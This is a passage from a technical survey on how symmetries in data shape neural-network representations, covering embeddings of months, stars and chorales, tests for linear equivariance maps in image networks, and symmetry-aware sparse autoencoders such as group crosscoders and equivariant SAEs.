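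The month and chorale results are evidence that the statistics are close to symmetric, but they don't test what training does. Storan and colleagues computed the "actual" embeddings from the eigenvectors of M, so the theorem guarantees a match once M is close to symmetric. In a harder test on held-out chorales, the symmetric model needed only 12 chorales to predict the embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.89, while the unsimplified table needed about 50 to do as well.

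They also examined ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, and obtained a cosine of 0.91, compared with 0.29 for shuffled labels. This is weaker support than it looks because they picked the layer where the pattern was strong and estimated the prediction's free parameters from the model's own activations.

### Stars on a sphere

The third test used the night sky. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) gave seven open models prompts such as "in star atlases X lies close to", with X replaced by 188 stars, constellations and other objects. They fitted a linear map from the leading principal components to positions on a sphere and tested it on objects left out of the fit. The map worked in every model except gpt-oss-120b, with best median errors between 12 and 21 degrees. For comparison, a typical constellation has a radius of 10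 to 15 degrees. They left open whether co-occurrence explains the sphere.

On a sphere, many rotations take one star to another, because rotating the sphere around a star leaves that star in place. The theorem for this case gives *spherical harmonics*, the sphere's counterpart of waves. Degree ℓ has 2ℓ + 1 harmonics. The three of degree 1 are the x, y and z coordinates of a star's direction, and the five of degree 2 are quadratic expressions such as xy. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects, the activations should contain a sphere in three dimensions and finer patterns in groups of five and seven dimensions.

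Storan and colleagues found harmonics in this order in five of the seven models. In Mistral Large 2, degrees 1 and 2 matched the true positions with cosines of 0.92 and 0.73, compared with 0.12 and 0.17 for shuffled objects. But the angle between two objects accounted for only 49% of the variance in their activations' dot products. Across the seven models, this share ranged from 7% to 58%. A direction that separates stars from constellations accounts for part of the remaining variance.

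The evidence from text is weaker. Storan and colleagues searched 24 old astronomy books and kept the four in which co-occurrence was significantly correlated with closeness in the sky. Embeddings from these books matched the degree-1 prediction with a cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects. They had selected the books for roughly the property the theory needs, so the result shows that such text exists, but not that training data in general have this symmetry. The Wikipedia sample, about 130 times larger, showed no such correlation, because words like "peacock" and "algol" usually mean something else there. In simulations, 32 to 64 times as much star-guide text would produce the agreement seen in Mistral Large 2. A large model could well have been trained on that much, but Storan and colleagues did not examine any model's training data.

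The sphere's purpose is also unclear. It weakens when the prompts are not about closeness in the sky, and the models can give star positions much more precisely than the sphere encodes them. When asked directly, gpt-oss-120b gives the coordinates of over 70% of the objects to within one degree, although its sphere is the weakest among the models.

### Does the argument carry over to large networks?

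The theorems cover only word embeddings, and the matches in large models are observations. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show how a non-linearity can change the resulting shape. They trained small autoencoders to compress 12 features with cyclic correlations, like those of the months, into fewer dimensions. Linear autoencoders projected the features onto the circular pattern. Those with a ReLU at the output did the same with fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, these ReLU autoencoders arranged the features in opposite pairs, and the ReLU removed the interference. With 12, each feature had its own direction, perpendicular to the others.

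The same happened on real text when Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders to record which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage. The months formed a circle with 1,000 dimensions and became nearly perpendicular with more, at sizes where Roman numerals still kept an ordered arrangement. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is common in language-model training, favours shared arrangements because they need less total weight.

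This experiment also bears on the dispute over fixed directions. Each month was a separate yes-or-no input, and a linear decoder recovered all twelve almost perfectly, yet their directions formed a circle. This is an example of Peng and colleagues' proposal that separate features with correlated strengths produce a curved shape.

Circles can also arise without any co-occurrence pattern. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers on a dial and showed it each pair only once, so that no two numbers were correlated. The network still learned circles, because sines and cosines are useful for computing the sum. Keeping only those coordinates left its accuracy at 94%, and removing them cut it to 3%. They call such features *value-coding*, in contrast to *presence-coding* features, which indicate that something occurred. They suggest distinguishing the two by checking whether the shape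 matches how often the features occur together.

Wave patterns in a plot of principal components are weak evidence. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes "phantom oscillations", waves that principal component analysis can produce from noise or smooth variation alone. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) warns that random motion also produces Lissajous curves, the looping figures that appear when one wave is plotted against another. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) explains that small patches of photographs have roughly wave-shaped components because their statistics are similar at every position. Karkada and colleagues present Lissajous curves as a new prediction of their theory. The curves do follow from it, but many other smooth patterns of similarity would also produce them. The sizes of the waves and the comparisons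 with shuffled labels are more informative.

### What uneven text does to the shapes

Real text is only roughly symmetric, and a broad asymmetry stretches the whole shape. Suppose writers contrast summer with winter more sharply than spring with autumn, so that the summer–winter entry is −0.6 instead of −0.4. The circle's two eigenvalues become 1.4 and 1.6, which stretches it into an ellipse with half-axes of 0.84 and 0.89. In the Wikipedia sample used by Storan and colleagues, the first two eigenvalues for the months were 2.17 and 1.59, so the ellipse is about 17% longer than it is wide.

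Other asymmetries displace individual words. "May" is usually a verb, and it appeared about six times as often as the other months. When Storan and colleagues kept only the uses that looked like dates, the average cosine for the months rose from 0.90 to 0.96. A language model can use context to make the same correction. In Gemma 2 2B, "May" on its own stayed out of place in every layer, but after "The month of the year is" it moved towards the circle through successive layers. In the embeddings of historical years, the curve has kinks at the two world wars, which a disproportionate number of Wikipedia articles cover.

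Some distortions come from how the model splits text into tokens. Gemma splits years into single digits, so it gives 1735, 1835 and 1935 similar activations. Its largest component for US states separates names with two tokens, such as West Virginia, from the rest. A shape predicted from word counts alone will miss these effects.

### What this means for choosing a dictionary

Before training a dictionary, a researcher can count how often a concept's words appear together, average the entries that a suspected symmetry would make equal, and check how much of the variance the averages explain. The count should include related words such as "ski", since they can preserve the shape when the concept's own words rarely appear together. If the fit is good, the eigenvalues indicate how many dimensions the concept needs and how to group them. The dimensions come mostly in pairs for a cycle, and in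 groups of three, five and seven for a sphere. For the four seasons, the circle's plane accounts for 2.8 of the total variance of 3.0, so a block of two atoms would capture 93% of it.

The theory gives the positions of the twelve months but does not describe the space between them, so it cannot determine whether such a block is better than one atom per word. In the weekday experiments, activations stayed close to seven spokes, which favours a separate atom for each day. The case for a block is stronger when the values lie close together along the curve, as the 365 dates of the year do.

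A symmetry-aware dictionary can use the prediction that the symmetry acts on the vectors through fixed matrices. For example, replacing each season with the next rotates the first two coordinates by 90 degrees and flips the sign of the third, and the same matrix does this for all four seasons. In word embeddings, this prediction follows from the symmetry of the counts, but in a deep network, whether it holds has to be measured.

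## Testing whether transforming the input acts linearly on activations

A symmetry-aware dictionary needs a fixed matrix M that converts the activation of any picture into the activation of the same picture after a transformation such as a quarter-turn. If f(x) is a layer's activation for the picture x, and gx is the turned picture, the requirement is

f(gx) = M f(x) for every picture x.

Erdogan and Lucic learn such a matrix alongside their equivariant SAE, but a researcher can look for one before training any dictionary. The search needs only a trained network and a set of images with their transformed copies.

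### Fitting a map to pairs of pictures

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) estimated such maps from data in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. They computed features f(x) for many pictures and f(gx) for their transformed copies, then searched for the matrix A and constant vector b that bring A f(x) + b closest to f(gx).

The first test used HOG, a hand-designed method that divides a picture into cells and counts the edges running in each direction within each cell. A half-turn only rearranges these counts, so the correct M is a permutation matrix, with a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Ordinary least squares failed to find it, because M had about a million entries and there were only 1,000 training pictures. Limiting each row to five non-zero entries recovered the half-turn exactly.

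They then studied AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position. Turning a picture moves its features and changes which filters respond, so each map moved the activations at each position to their new place and then mixed the channels, which are the outputs of the different filters. To test a map, Lenc and Vedaldi transformed the pictures, used the map to undo the transformation at one layer, and let the remaining layers classify the result. AlexNet misclassified 43% of the original pictures, and the table shows its error on the transformed ones.

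| Layer with the map | Horizontal flip | Vertical flip | Quarter-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 44% | 75% | 75% |
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 44% |
| 2 | 45% | 46% | 46% |
| 3 | 45% | 46% | 47% |
| 4 | 44% | 48% | 49% |
| 5 | 44% | 51% | 53% |

For quarter-turns, a map at the first layer removed almost all the damage, and a map at the fifth removed about two thirds. Horizontal flips needed no map, because AlexNet already responds almost identically to a picture and its mirror image. By the researchers' criterion, 255 of the 256 channels in the fifth layer were approximately invariant to horizontal flips, but only 56 to quarter-turns.

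### Neurons that come in rotated families

*What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) points out that a network can become equivariant by learning either features that don't change when the input is transformed or groups of features that exchange values. InceptionV1 has clear examples of such groups. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) describe ten neurons in one layer that respond to curves. Each responds most strongly to curves of one orientation and less as the curve turns away from it, and together the ten cover all orientations.

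*High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes another family of rotated features, which respond where a fine pattern meets a coarse one. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) showed that networks learn many transformed copies of the same feature, connected by symmetric weights, without being designed to.

To see what M looks like here, take four idealised curve neurons that prefer curves facing up, left, down and right. A curve facing mostly up and somewhat left might produce the activation (0.9, 0.4, 0, 0.1). After a quarter-turn anticlockwise, whatever faced up now faces left, so each value moves to the next neuron and the activation becomes (0.1, 0.9, 0.4, 0). The matrix that does this for every curve is the permutation matrix P with rows

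(0, 0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0).

Applying P twice gives the half-turn, and applying it four times restores the original activation, so P⁴ is the identity matrix.

P also splits into irreducible pieces. The sum of the four values stays the same, and their alternating sum x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄ changes sign. The differences p = x₁ − x₃ and q = x₂ − x₄ become −q and p, which is a quarter-turn in the plane, so (0.9, 0.3) in the example becomes (−0.3, 0.9). One can describe the four neurons either as rotated copies of one detector or as a constant, a value that changes sign, and a pair that rotates.

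In real families, a rotation may not move each neuron's value exactly onto another neuron. If InceptionV1's ten curve neurons were evenly spaced, they would be 36 degrees apart, and a quarter-turn would move each value two and a half places. M would then have to blend the values of neighbouring neurons, which is possible only because each neuron's response fades gradually as the curve rotates. Known families can also be incomplete: *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that SAEs found additional curve detectors in the gaps between the known ones. Fitting M doesn't require finding every member of a family first, because M acts on the whole activation.

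### When a map can exist

*Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (Sun, 2026) gives an exact condition for when a map can take each input's activation to the activation of the transformed input. Any two inputs with the same activation must still share an activation after the transformation. This is necessary because a map cannot send one activation to two different values, and sufficient because each activation then determines a single output.

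Suppose an input consists of two numbers (u, v), and a layer keeps u and drops v. The inputs (1, 0) and (1, 5) both have activation 1. If the transformation swaps the two numbers, the inputs become (0, 1) and (5, 1), with activations 0 and 5. No function can map the activation 1 to both 0 and 5. A probe could still read u perfectly, so a successful probe doesn't show that a map from original to transformed activations exists.

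An edge filter fails in the same way. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (*Measuring Learned Equivariance*, 2026) applied a filter that measures brightness changes from left to right to all 65,536 black-and-white pictures of 4 × 4 pixels. They then measured how much information the outputs before and after a rotation share, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 1 for a half-turn, because the filter's output only moves and changes sign. It was 0.20 for a quarter-turn, because the output after the turn depends on vertical brightness changes in the original picture, which the filter had discarded.

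No M works if the transformation moves information the layer discards into what it keeps. The amount discarded doesn't matter in itself. For example, a layer that records only a picture's average brightness loses nearly everything, but M = 1 works for a quarter-turn because the average doesn't change. For a linear layer f(x) = Wx, M must satisfy MW = Wg, where g is the matrix of the transformation. Sun proves that such an M exists exactly when g sends every input with Wx = 0 to an input that W also maps to 0.

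When this condition fails, even the best matrix may be only slightly more accurate than assuming that the activations don't change. Suppose the layer again keeps only u, and the transformation rotates (u, v) by 30 degrees, so that u becomes 0.87u − 0.5v. If u and v are uncorrelated and vary equally, the best prediction is 0.87u, and its typical error is 97% of the error from assuming that u hasn't changed. Sun derives a general formula for this ratio but finds that it is far too optimistic for real networks, whose activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

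The condition can be checked without fitting anything. Sun counted two images as equal if a network's outputs for them were closer together than those for 99% of image pairs. Depending on the network, 25–46% of the equal pairs still met this standard after a change of hue, and 58–82% did after blurring. Chance would give about 1%. The condition therefore holds only approximately in these four networks.

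### Maps that are not matrices

Sun's condition guarantees a map, but the map need not be linear. Suppose a layer represents a hue h by three numbers:

(cos h, sin h, cos 2h).

Rotating the hue by 45 degrees changes the third number to cos(2h + 90°), which equals −sin 2h, or −2 cos h sin h. The first two numbers determine this value, so a map exists, but it isn't linear because no fixed weighted sum of the three numbers equals −2 cos h sin h for every hue.

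Adding sin 2h as a fourth number solves the problem, because M can then rotate the first pair by 45 degrees and the second by 90. Sun proves more generally that, for continuous rotations, a layer with one pair of coordinates for each wave must keep or drop both members of each pair. A dictionary block with only one member of a pair could not transform linearly.

Products and squares are common in real networks. Schlesinger and colleagues built an exactly equivariant representation that included squared values, and the best fitted matrices still left errors of about 0.7. A researcher relying on fitted matrices would have wrongly concluded that the representation was not equivariant. A poor fit therefore rules out the simple matrix that a symmetry-aware dictionary needs, but it does not rule out equivariance in general.

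For real networks, Schlesinger and colleagues use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which requires no fitting. It compares the pairwise similarities within a set of activations before and after the transformation. If M is a rotation or reflection, it preserves every dot product and CKA equals 1, so a lower score rules out such an M. The matrices of any finite group become rotations and reflections in suitable coordinates, but the network's own coordinates may not be suitable. Scores near 1 should also be interpreted with caution, because CKA can miss real damage to the activations.

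In networks whose design didn't enforce equivariance, training on rotated copies of the data raised the final layer's CKA on most of the tasks tested. The exception was colouring grey images, possibly because that task depends more on texture than on position.

### Rotating the hue of an object

Sun's main experiment used the object detector YOLO11n. Sun rendered six simple shapes in 72 hues, averaged one layer's activations over position and pose, and subtracted each shape's average over all hues. This left a closed curve for each shape, which Sun split into waves that complete one, two, three or more cycles as the hue goes round once.

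The first two waves accounted for 84–88% of the variation for every shape. Their planes were nearly the same across shapes, with cosines of at least 0.96. The shapes differed mainly in how much of the variation lay in each plane. For the circle, the first wave accounted for 61% and the second for 28%, while for the star, the first accounted for 39% and the second for 48%.

These figures come from one fairly early layer. The first two waves accounted for 66% of the variation in a deeper layer of the same network. In DINOv2, their share fell from 94% in the first block to 50% in the last.

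Much of this structure did not come from training. In an untrained copy of YOLO11n, the first two waves carried 97.6% of the variation, compared with 86.8% in the trained network. The average red, green and blue values of the pixels alone gave 95%. This is expected, because each colour value rises and falls once as the hue goes round the circle. Researchers who find a circle inside a network should therefore check for it in the raw input and in an untrained copy before concluding that the network learned it.

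Even with shared planes, one map did not work everywhere. Sun fitted maps on four shapes and tested them on the other two at five sites, each a particular layer of a particular network. Maps fitted separately to 40-degree stretches of the hue circle beat leaving the activation unchanged by factors of 1.55 to 15.9. The best single family of maps for the whole circle did worse than leaving the activation unchanged at all five sites. Sun attributes such failures to differences between the shapes' curves. This suggests that dictionaries using one fixed matrix may work poorly, at least for hue.

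### Checking a fitted map

Quarter-turns and flips only rearrange pixels, but rotating a picture by other angles cuts off its corners and requires interpolation, which blurs it. Schlesinger and colleagues measured this damage by running their test on raw pixels, without a network, which gives a floor for the network's error.

The architecture can also break the symmetry. Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues (2025) found in *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights* that the average filter in a layer tends to become symmetric during training, except in layers that skip every other position. With the usual image size, these layers use the zero padding only along the top and left edges. Symmetry returned when the researchers made the padding even on all sides. A poor fit in one of these layers may therefore reflect its padding rather than what the network has learned.

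A fitted map M has to predict the transformed activations better than assuming that nothing changes. *Learning image representations tied to ego-motion* (2015) tests this by dividing the map's error by the distance between the original and transformed activations, so 0 means a perfect map and 1 means no improvement over leaving the activation unchanged. Without this comparison, almost any map close to the identity would appear to fit a horizontal flip in AlexNet very well. If the activation hardly changes, there is little change for M to capture, and an ordinary dictionary can treat the feature as invariant.

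A large matrix can also memorise its training pairs, as least squares did with HOG, so the error must be measured on unseen pictures. In some tests on photographs, Sun kept all crops of a photograph on the same side of the train-test split. Holding out whole shapes or starting hues is a harder test, and it checks the kind of generalisation a dictionary needs. Fitting the same kind of map to randomly mismatched pairs shows how well it can do when the pairs have no real relationship.

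The maps should also compose. If M₉₀ is the matrix for a quarter-turn, M₉₀² should match the matrix fitted separately to half-turns, and M₉₀⁴ should be close to the identity. Checking these powers exposes small errors because they compound. For example, if a fit returns 0.9P instead of P for the four curve neurons, the predicted activations are only 10% too weak after one quarter-turn, but after four they are down to 66% of their original size.

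Passing this test is not enough, since the identity matrix passes it perfectly. Sun also points out that exact maps compose automatically, because applying the map for g to f(x) gives f(gx), and then applying the map for h gives f(hgx). A failure is therefore evidence against the fitted matrices rather than the group.

In a small image classifier, Sun scored maps by how much they reduced the error in the network's output, as a fraction of the error with no map applied. A linear map fitted directly to a 90-degree hue change scored 0.29, and two 45-degree steps scored 0.24. Adding a small convolution to the maps raised the scores to 0.51 and 0.47. However, different routes to the same total hue change agreed more closely for the purely linear maps, so agreement between routes is a poor guide to accuracy.

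The last check is to put the mapped activation back into the network and see whether the later layers respond as they would to the transformed picture. They may not, even when the mapped activation is close to the transformed picture's activation. For vertical flips in the deeper layers of AlexNet, Lenc and Vedaldi found that maps fitted to the activations reproduced them more closely than maps trained to preserve the classification, but led to more classification errors. For a 90-degree change of hue in photographs, Sun's linear maps for ResNet-50, another image classifier, scored 0.60 in the first of four stages and 0.10 in the last.

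Some measures can give a higher score to a map that badly distorts the output than to a more accurate one. A projection score, for example, measures only movement in the direction of the true change. If the true change is (1, 0), a map that produces (0.8, 0) scores 0.8 and misses by 0.2, while a map that produces (1, 5) scores 1 and misses by 5.

Sun found decoys of this kind in practice. Across 42 combinations of site and transformation, a random orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection chosen without any fitting) had the best projection score in 15. In all 42, applying it left the network's output further from the correct one than doing nothing.

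Sun also trained YOLO11n to classify objects by hue and compared its detections after an edit to the activations with those after a real 90-degree recolouring. The F1 score was 0.905 for a fitted linear map, 0.008 with no edit and 0.000 for the random matrix. In the small image classifier, a map trained on mismatched pairs had a projection of 1.27, compared with 0.82 for one trained on correct pairs. But the mismatched map did better than no edit on only 11% of images, compared with 84% for the correctly trained map.

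## Training dictionaries that account for symmetry

A researcher who knows how a transformation acts on activations can build that knowledge into a dictionary in two ways. In a group crosscoder, each atom contains a feature's direction under every transformation. In an equivariant SAE, each atom contains the feature in only one orientation, and a single matrix M produces the others.

### What ignoring symmetry costs

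Suppose a network detects 50 shapes, each in four orientations. An ordinary SAE may need 200 atoms, one for each shape in each orientation. If a quarter-turn multiplies every activation by the same matrix M, 50 atoms are enough, because the atom d for an upright shape gives the directions for the other three orientations as Md, M²d and M³d.

Removing atoms reduces the total number of learned parameters only if the dictionary is large enough. In a layer of 256 neurons, dropping 150 atoms removes 38,400 parameters, but the matrix M adds 65,536, so the total falls only with more than 85 shapes. Dictionaries normally have thousands of atoms, though. With 2,048 shapes, separate atoms for the three extra orientations would take about 1.6 million parameters, compared with 65,536 for M.

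Ordinary training also uses data inefficiently, since each of the 200 atoms is trained on only a quarter of the examples of its shape. This problem is older than SAEs. Sparse dictionaries learned from photographs contained many copies of the same edge detector at different positions, sizes and orientations. In *The Statistical Inefficiency of Sparse Coding for Images*, Bergstra, Courville and Bengio (2011) separated these three properties from the detector itself. Their model had a single edge detector in its dictionary and outperformed standard sparse coding.

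SAEs trained on neural networks can contain the same kind of repetition. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, the extra latents gave a more complete set of curve detectors, but the dictionary still had a separate latent for each orientation.

### Sparse coding with exact symmetry

For a finite group, the simplest remedy is to add every transformed copy of each atom to the dictionary. *Dictionary Learning under Symmetries via Group Representations* (2023) describes this as the immediate solution and concentrates on continuous groups, which would need infinitely many copies. Another option is to apply the transformation after adding up the atoms. In *Disentangling images with Lie group transformations and sparse coding* (2020), an image is

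I = T(s)(α₁φ₁ + … + αₙφₙ),

where the αᵢ describe the pattern and T(s) moves or rotates the whole of it by an amount s. Without T(s), rotating an image changes its list of strengths in a way that mixes up what the pattern is with how someone has turned it.

Shewmake, Miolane and Olshausen took the first route in *Group Equivariant Sparse Coding* (2023). Every atom φ(g) in their model is a transformed copy of one original atom, and an image is the sum of these copies weighted by strengths a(g). An iterative procedure finds the strengths by letting overlapping atoms suppress each other. The overlap between two copies depends only on the transformation that leads from one to the other, so the same pattern of suppression applies to every copy. They prove that the resulting strengths are equivariant, meaning that if a transformation h acts on the image, the strength of copy g moves to copy hg.

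They tested this on artificial scenes assembled from hand-built atoms and then shifted. The method requires the exact effect of each transformation to be specified, which is easy for images because a shift by five pixels moves every pixel by five. For a trained network's activations, researchers have to estimate the effect from data, so the newer methods learn it.

### Group crosscoders

A crosscoder is an SAE variant that reconstructs several related activations at once, such as those from different layers. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) applies the idea to the activations that one image produces under a group of 32 transformations. The group consists of 16 rotations, in steps of 22.5 degrees, and the same rotations combined with a mirror flip.

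Let x₀ be the activation at one point of the original image, and let x be the 32 activations at the matching points of its transformed copies, joined end to end. The encoder receives only x₀, but the decoder has to predict all of x:

z = ReLU(Ex₀ + b), x̂ = Dz + c.

The loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁‖D₁‖ + … + zₙ‖Dₙ‖),

where Dᵢ is the atom in column i of D. With the factors ‖Dᵢ‖ in the penalty, the atoms don't need a fixed length. Each atom consists of 32 blocks, one for each transformation. An active latent thus predicts what the layer will do if someone turns or flips the image.

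Gorton trained this on activations from the InceptionV1 layer that contains the curve detectors, taking ten points from each photograph. Gorton used a circular mask to exclude points near the border, which rotation would disturb. Gorton applied the reverse transformation to the grid of activations to find the same point in a transformed image.

The blocks let us compare two features up to rotation. For example, suppose the only rotations are quarter-turns and four idealised neurons prefer curves facing up, left, down and right. The atom for an upward curve has the blocks (up, left, down, right), because successive turns activate the neurons in that order. The atom for a leftward curve has (left, down, right, up). No block matches, so the cosine similarity of the two atoms is 0. If we move the first block of the second atom to the end three times, it becomes (up, left, down, right) and the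 similarity rises to 1, because the two atoms describe the same curve a quarter-turn apart.

In general, Gorton scores a pair of features by

Sᵢⱼ = largest value of cos(Dᵢ, gDⱼ) over all g in the group,

where g reorders the blocks of Dⱼ and leaves the numbers inside each block alone. For a mirror flip, the rotated and reflected halves of the atom also change places, and part of the order reverses because a mirror image turns the opposite way.

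Comparing the blocks within one atom can reveal a feature's symmetry without anyone labelling it first. A line looks the same after a half-turn, so in the simplified setting its atom has the blocks (horizontal, vertical, horizontal, vertical), and the first matches the third. Gorton found this pattern in a line feature from InceptionV1. For curve features, the blocks matched again only after a full turn.

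Gorton also used the scores Sᵢⱼ to map all the features with UMAP, a method that places similar items near each other in a few dimensions. The features formed clusters that largely matched families researchers had already proposed for this layer. One cluster ranged from sharp corners to gentle divots. On a similar map for an ordinary SAE, the boundaries between families were less distinct.

All of these findings come from plots. Gorton gives no numbers for reconstruction error or for how well the clusters match the known families. The comparison with the ordinary SAE is also uneven, because Sᵢⱼ ignores rotation while the ordinary SAE's map used plain cosine similarity. Some of the tidier clustering may therefore come from the similarity measure rather than the dictionary. Gorton describes an earlier method that would make a fairer comparison. It records an ordinary SAE's latents on transformed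 copies of many images and applies the same reordering to them, but the paper includes no results for it.

Group crosscoders also need many parameters. Each atom's length is the number of neurons multiplied by the number of transformations, so in a layer of 256 neurons, an atom for this group of 32 transformations would contain 8,192 numbers. The number of latents doesn't fall, because photographs contain curves in all orientations and the encoder sees only the original image, so each orientation still needs its own latent. The reordering shows that these latents belong together but doesn't merge them.

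In return, the method lets different features transform by different matrices, because it learns each atom's blocks separately. This could help with changes of hue, where a single family of maps failed in Sun's tests.

### Equivariant sparse autoencoders

Erdogan and Lucic extend the linear representation hypothesis to transformed inputs. If f(x) is the activation for a picture x in its reference orientation, and gᵖx is the same picture after p quarter-turns, they assume that

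f(gᵖx) ≈ Mᵖ(z₁d₁ + … + zₙdₙ).

The latents zᵢ depend on the picture but not on p, so the encoder has to return the same latents for every orientation. M then restores the orientation. A second learned matrix, R, handles mirror flips. Every symmetry of a square is some number of quarter-turns, with or without a flip first, so the products MᵖRᑫ, with q equal to 0 or 1, cover all eight.

An ordinary encoder can be too simple to ignore orientation. Suppose the four orientations of a feature produce the activations (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). A latent of the form ReLU(w · x + b) cannot respond equally to all four unless w is zero, because w · x has opposite signs at opposite points. With one hidden layer, the encoder can compute

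ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₂),

which equals 1 at all four points. Erdogan and Lucic noticed that linear encoders could fail to become invariant, so they use encoders with two layers. The decoder stays linear. In this example it needs only the atom (1, 0), and multiplying by the quarter-turn matrix three times recovers the activation (0, −1).

Training goes as follows:

1. Choose one reference picture from each orbit and generate its transformed copies.
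2. Run the network on all of them and record the activations.
3. Train the encoder and decoder to disregard the transformation.
4. Separately, fit M by minimising the squared distance between f(gᵖx) and Mᵖf(x), averaged over pictures and values of p. Fit R as well if the group includes flips.
5. To reconstruct the activation of a picture turned p times, multiply the decoder's output by Mᵖ.

Steps 3 and 4 are independent, so they can happen in either order. M starts as the identity matrix, which is already correct if the network is invariant. Training does not force M⁴ to be the identity, so the powers of M still need checking. Once M is known, comparing an atom d with Md shows whether the atom's feature is invariant or changes with orientation.

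Erdogan and Lucic tried three losses for step 3. *Canonical reconstruction* makes the SAE rebuild the reference activation from every transformed copy:

‖f(x) − D enc(f(gᵖx))‖²,

where enc is the encoder and D the decoder. *Latent invariance* instead penalises differences between the latents of a picture and those of its transformed copies. *Output invariance* does the same for the reconstructions.

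### How much of the change one matrix explains

Erdogan and Lucic ran four experiments, one with artificial activations and three with images. For the images, they scored M by R², the share of the variance in the transformed activations that M predicts, and compared this with the score for assuming that the activations don't change. The table gives both scores for quarter-turns. Its last column, calculated from the other two, shows how much M explains of the variance that the no-change assumption leaves unexplained.

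| Network | Images | R² with M | R² for no change | Share of the remainder explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional autoencoder | Shapes | 0.993 | 0.176 | 99% |
| MLP autoencoder | Shapes | 0.998 | 0.668 | 99% |
| Vision transformer | Shapes | 0.981 | 0.950 | 62% |
| ConvNeXt encoder | Galaxies | 0.942 | 0.908 | 37% |
| DinoBloom | Blood cells | 0.883 | 0.777 | 48% |

The two autoencoders, networks that compress and rebuild their input, give the best results. They are also the easiest cases, because Erdogan and Lucic trained them on rotated copies of the same simple shapes. M explains only 62% of the change in the vision transformer's activations when the picture turns, and little more than a third for the galaxy network. The vision transformer still scores 0.981, almost as high as the autoencoders, but its activations barely change under rotation. If flips were included, the last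 column would range from 38% to 97%, and the three pretrained networks would again be well below the autoencoders.

These scores also limit reconstruction. On blood cells, even a perfect copy of the reference activation would leave about 12% of the variance unexplained after multiplication by M. An ordinary SAE has no such limit, because it reconstructs each orientation directly.

### Better probes and worse reconstruction

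In the artificial experiment, Erdogan and Lucic placed between 8 and 32 features in a 16-dimensional space, each with several transformed versions. They knew the true directions, so they matched them one to one with the learned atoms and averaged the cosines. They also tested whether a probe on a few latents could detect each feature. Equivariant SAEs did better than ordinary SAEs and group crosscoders on both measures but were worse at reconstruction. They used far fewer parameters than the crosscoder or the widened SAEs. The artificial data were built to satisfy the method's assumptions, so the results confirm that it can work when those assumptions hold.

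In the shapes experiment, each picture had four shapes, one per quarter, drawn from eight possible shapes. Erdogan and Lucic defined 180 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture contains an L in a given orientation. They trained probes on the few entries of the SAE's output that differed most between "yes" and "no" pictures. The table shows average F1 scores for probes on four entries, with quarter-turns and four active latents. The equivariant SAE used canonical reconstruction.

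| Question | Ordinary SAE | Equivariant SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Is the shape present? | 0.667 | 0.745 |
| Is it present in this orientation? | 0.563 | 0.760 |
| Is it present in this position? | 0.274 | 0.405 |
| Is it present in this orientation and position? | 0.343 | 0.509 |

The best equivariant SAE outperformed every competing method in 79 of the 80 published combinations of question type, symmetry, sparsity and number of entries. The competing methods included Archetypal SAEs, whose atoms must be mixtures of real activations, and SAEs with enough extra latents to give every orientation its own latent. The extra latents helped ordinary SAEs in only about a quarter of the combinations, so dictionary size alone doesn't explain the equivariant SAEs' advantage.

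It did not come from the more powerful encoder either. A two-layer encoder alone had improved an ordinary SAE's probes in *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, the earlier workshop version of the work, but in the later experiments Erdogan and Lucic gave all the SAEs two-layer encoders.

The largest gains are harder to interpret. They are on questions about a shape's orientation and position, which depend on how many times the whole picture has been turned. The equivariant SAE must be given this number, p, and its output includes the factor Mᵖ, so the output already contains information that answers these questions. An ordinary SAE must preserve that information from the activation. This difference probably explains some of the jump from 0.563 to 0.760. The gain from 0.667 to 0.745 is better evidence, because turning a picture doesn't change which shapes it contains.

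The other two experiments avoid this problem because their labels don't depend on orientation and their probes use the latents directly, before M is applied. One used 10,000 images of galaxies in four classes, and the other used 41,906 images of blood cells in 18 classes. In both, equivariant SAEs gave the most accurate probes at every sparsity level tested. On galaxies, these probes became as accurate as probes on the raw activations as the number of latents increased. Averaging an ordinary SAE's latents over all rotated copies of an image would be a useful further control, since those averages are invariant too.

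The best loss depended on the dataset. Canonical reconstruction and output invariance gave much better probes than latent invariance on galaxies, but latent invariance was best on blood cells, so a researcher would have to try all three.

The equivariant SAEs generally reconstructed activations better than competing methods on the two small autoencoders, but worse on the vision transformer, the galaxy network and the blood-cell network. Of the three losses, the one that gave the worst probes on galaxies also gave the best reconstructions.

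We should expect some conflict between accurate reconstruction and good probe performance. An encoder that discards orientation loses detail that differs between orientations. A galaxy classifier doesn't need that detail, but losing it increases reconstruction error. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, from the Kempner Institute, reached a related conclusion from other experiments, that plots of reconstruction against sparsity are not enough to compare how well SAEs extract concepts. Good probe performance on a handful of labels is not enough either, because an SAE could capture the class of a galaxy and lose everything else that the network represents.

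### What the method requires

The symmetry group must be finite, and the researcher must know it in advance. Erdogan and Lucic list larger and continuous groups as future work. Their use of powers of M suits groups built by repeating one transformation, with or without a flip. Rotations in three dimensions would need more matrices, and the order of multiplication would matter.

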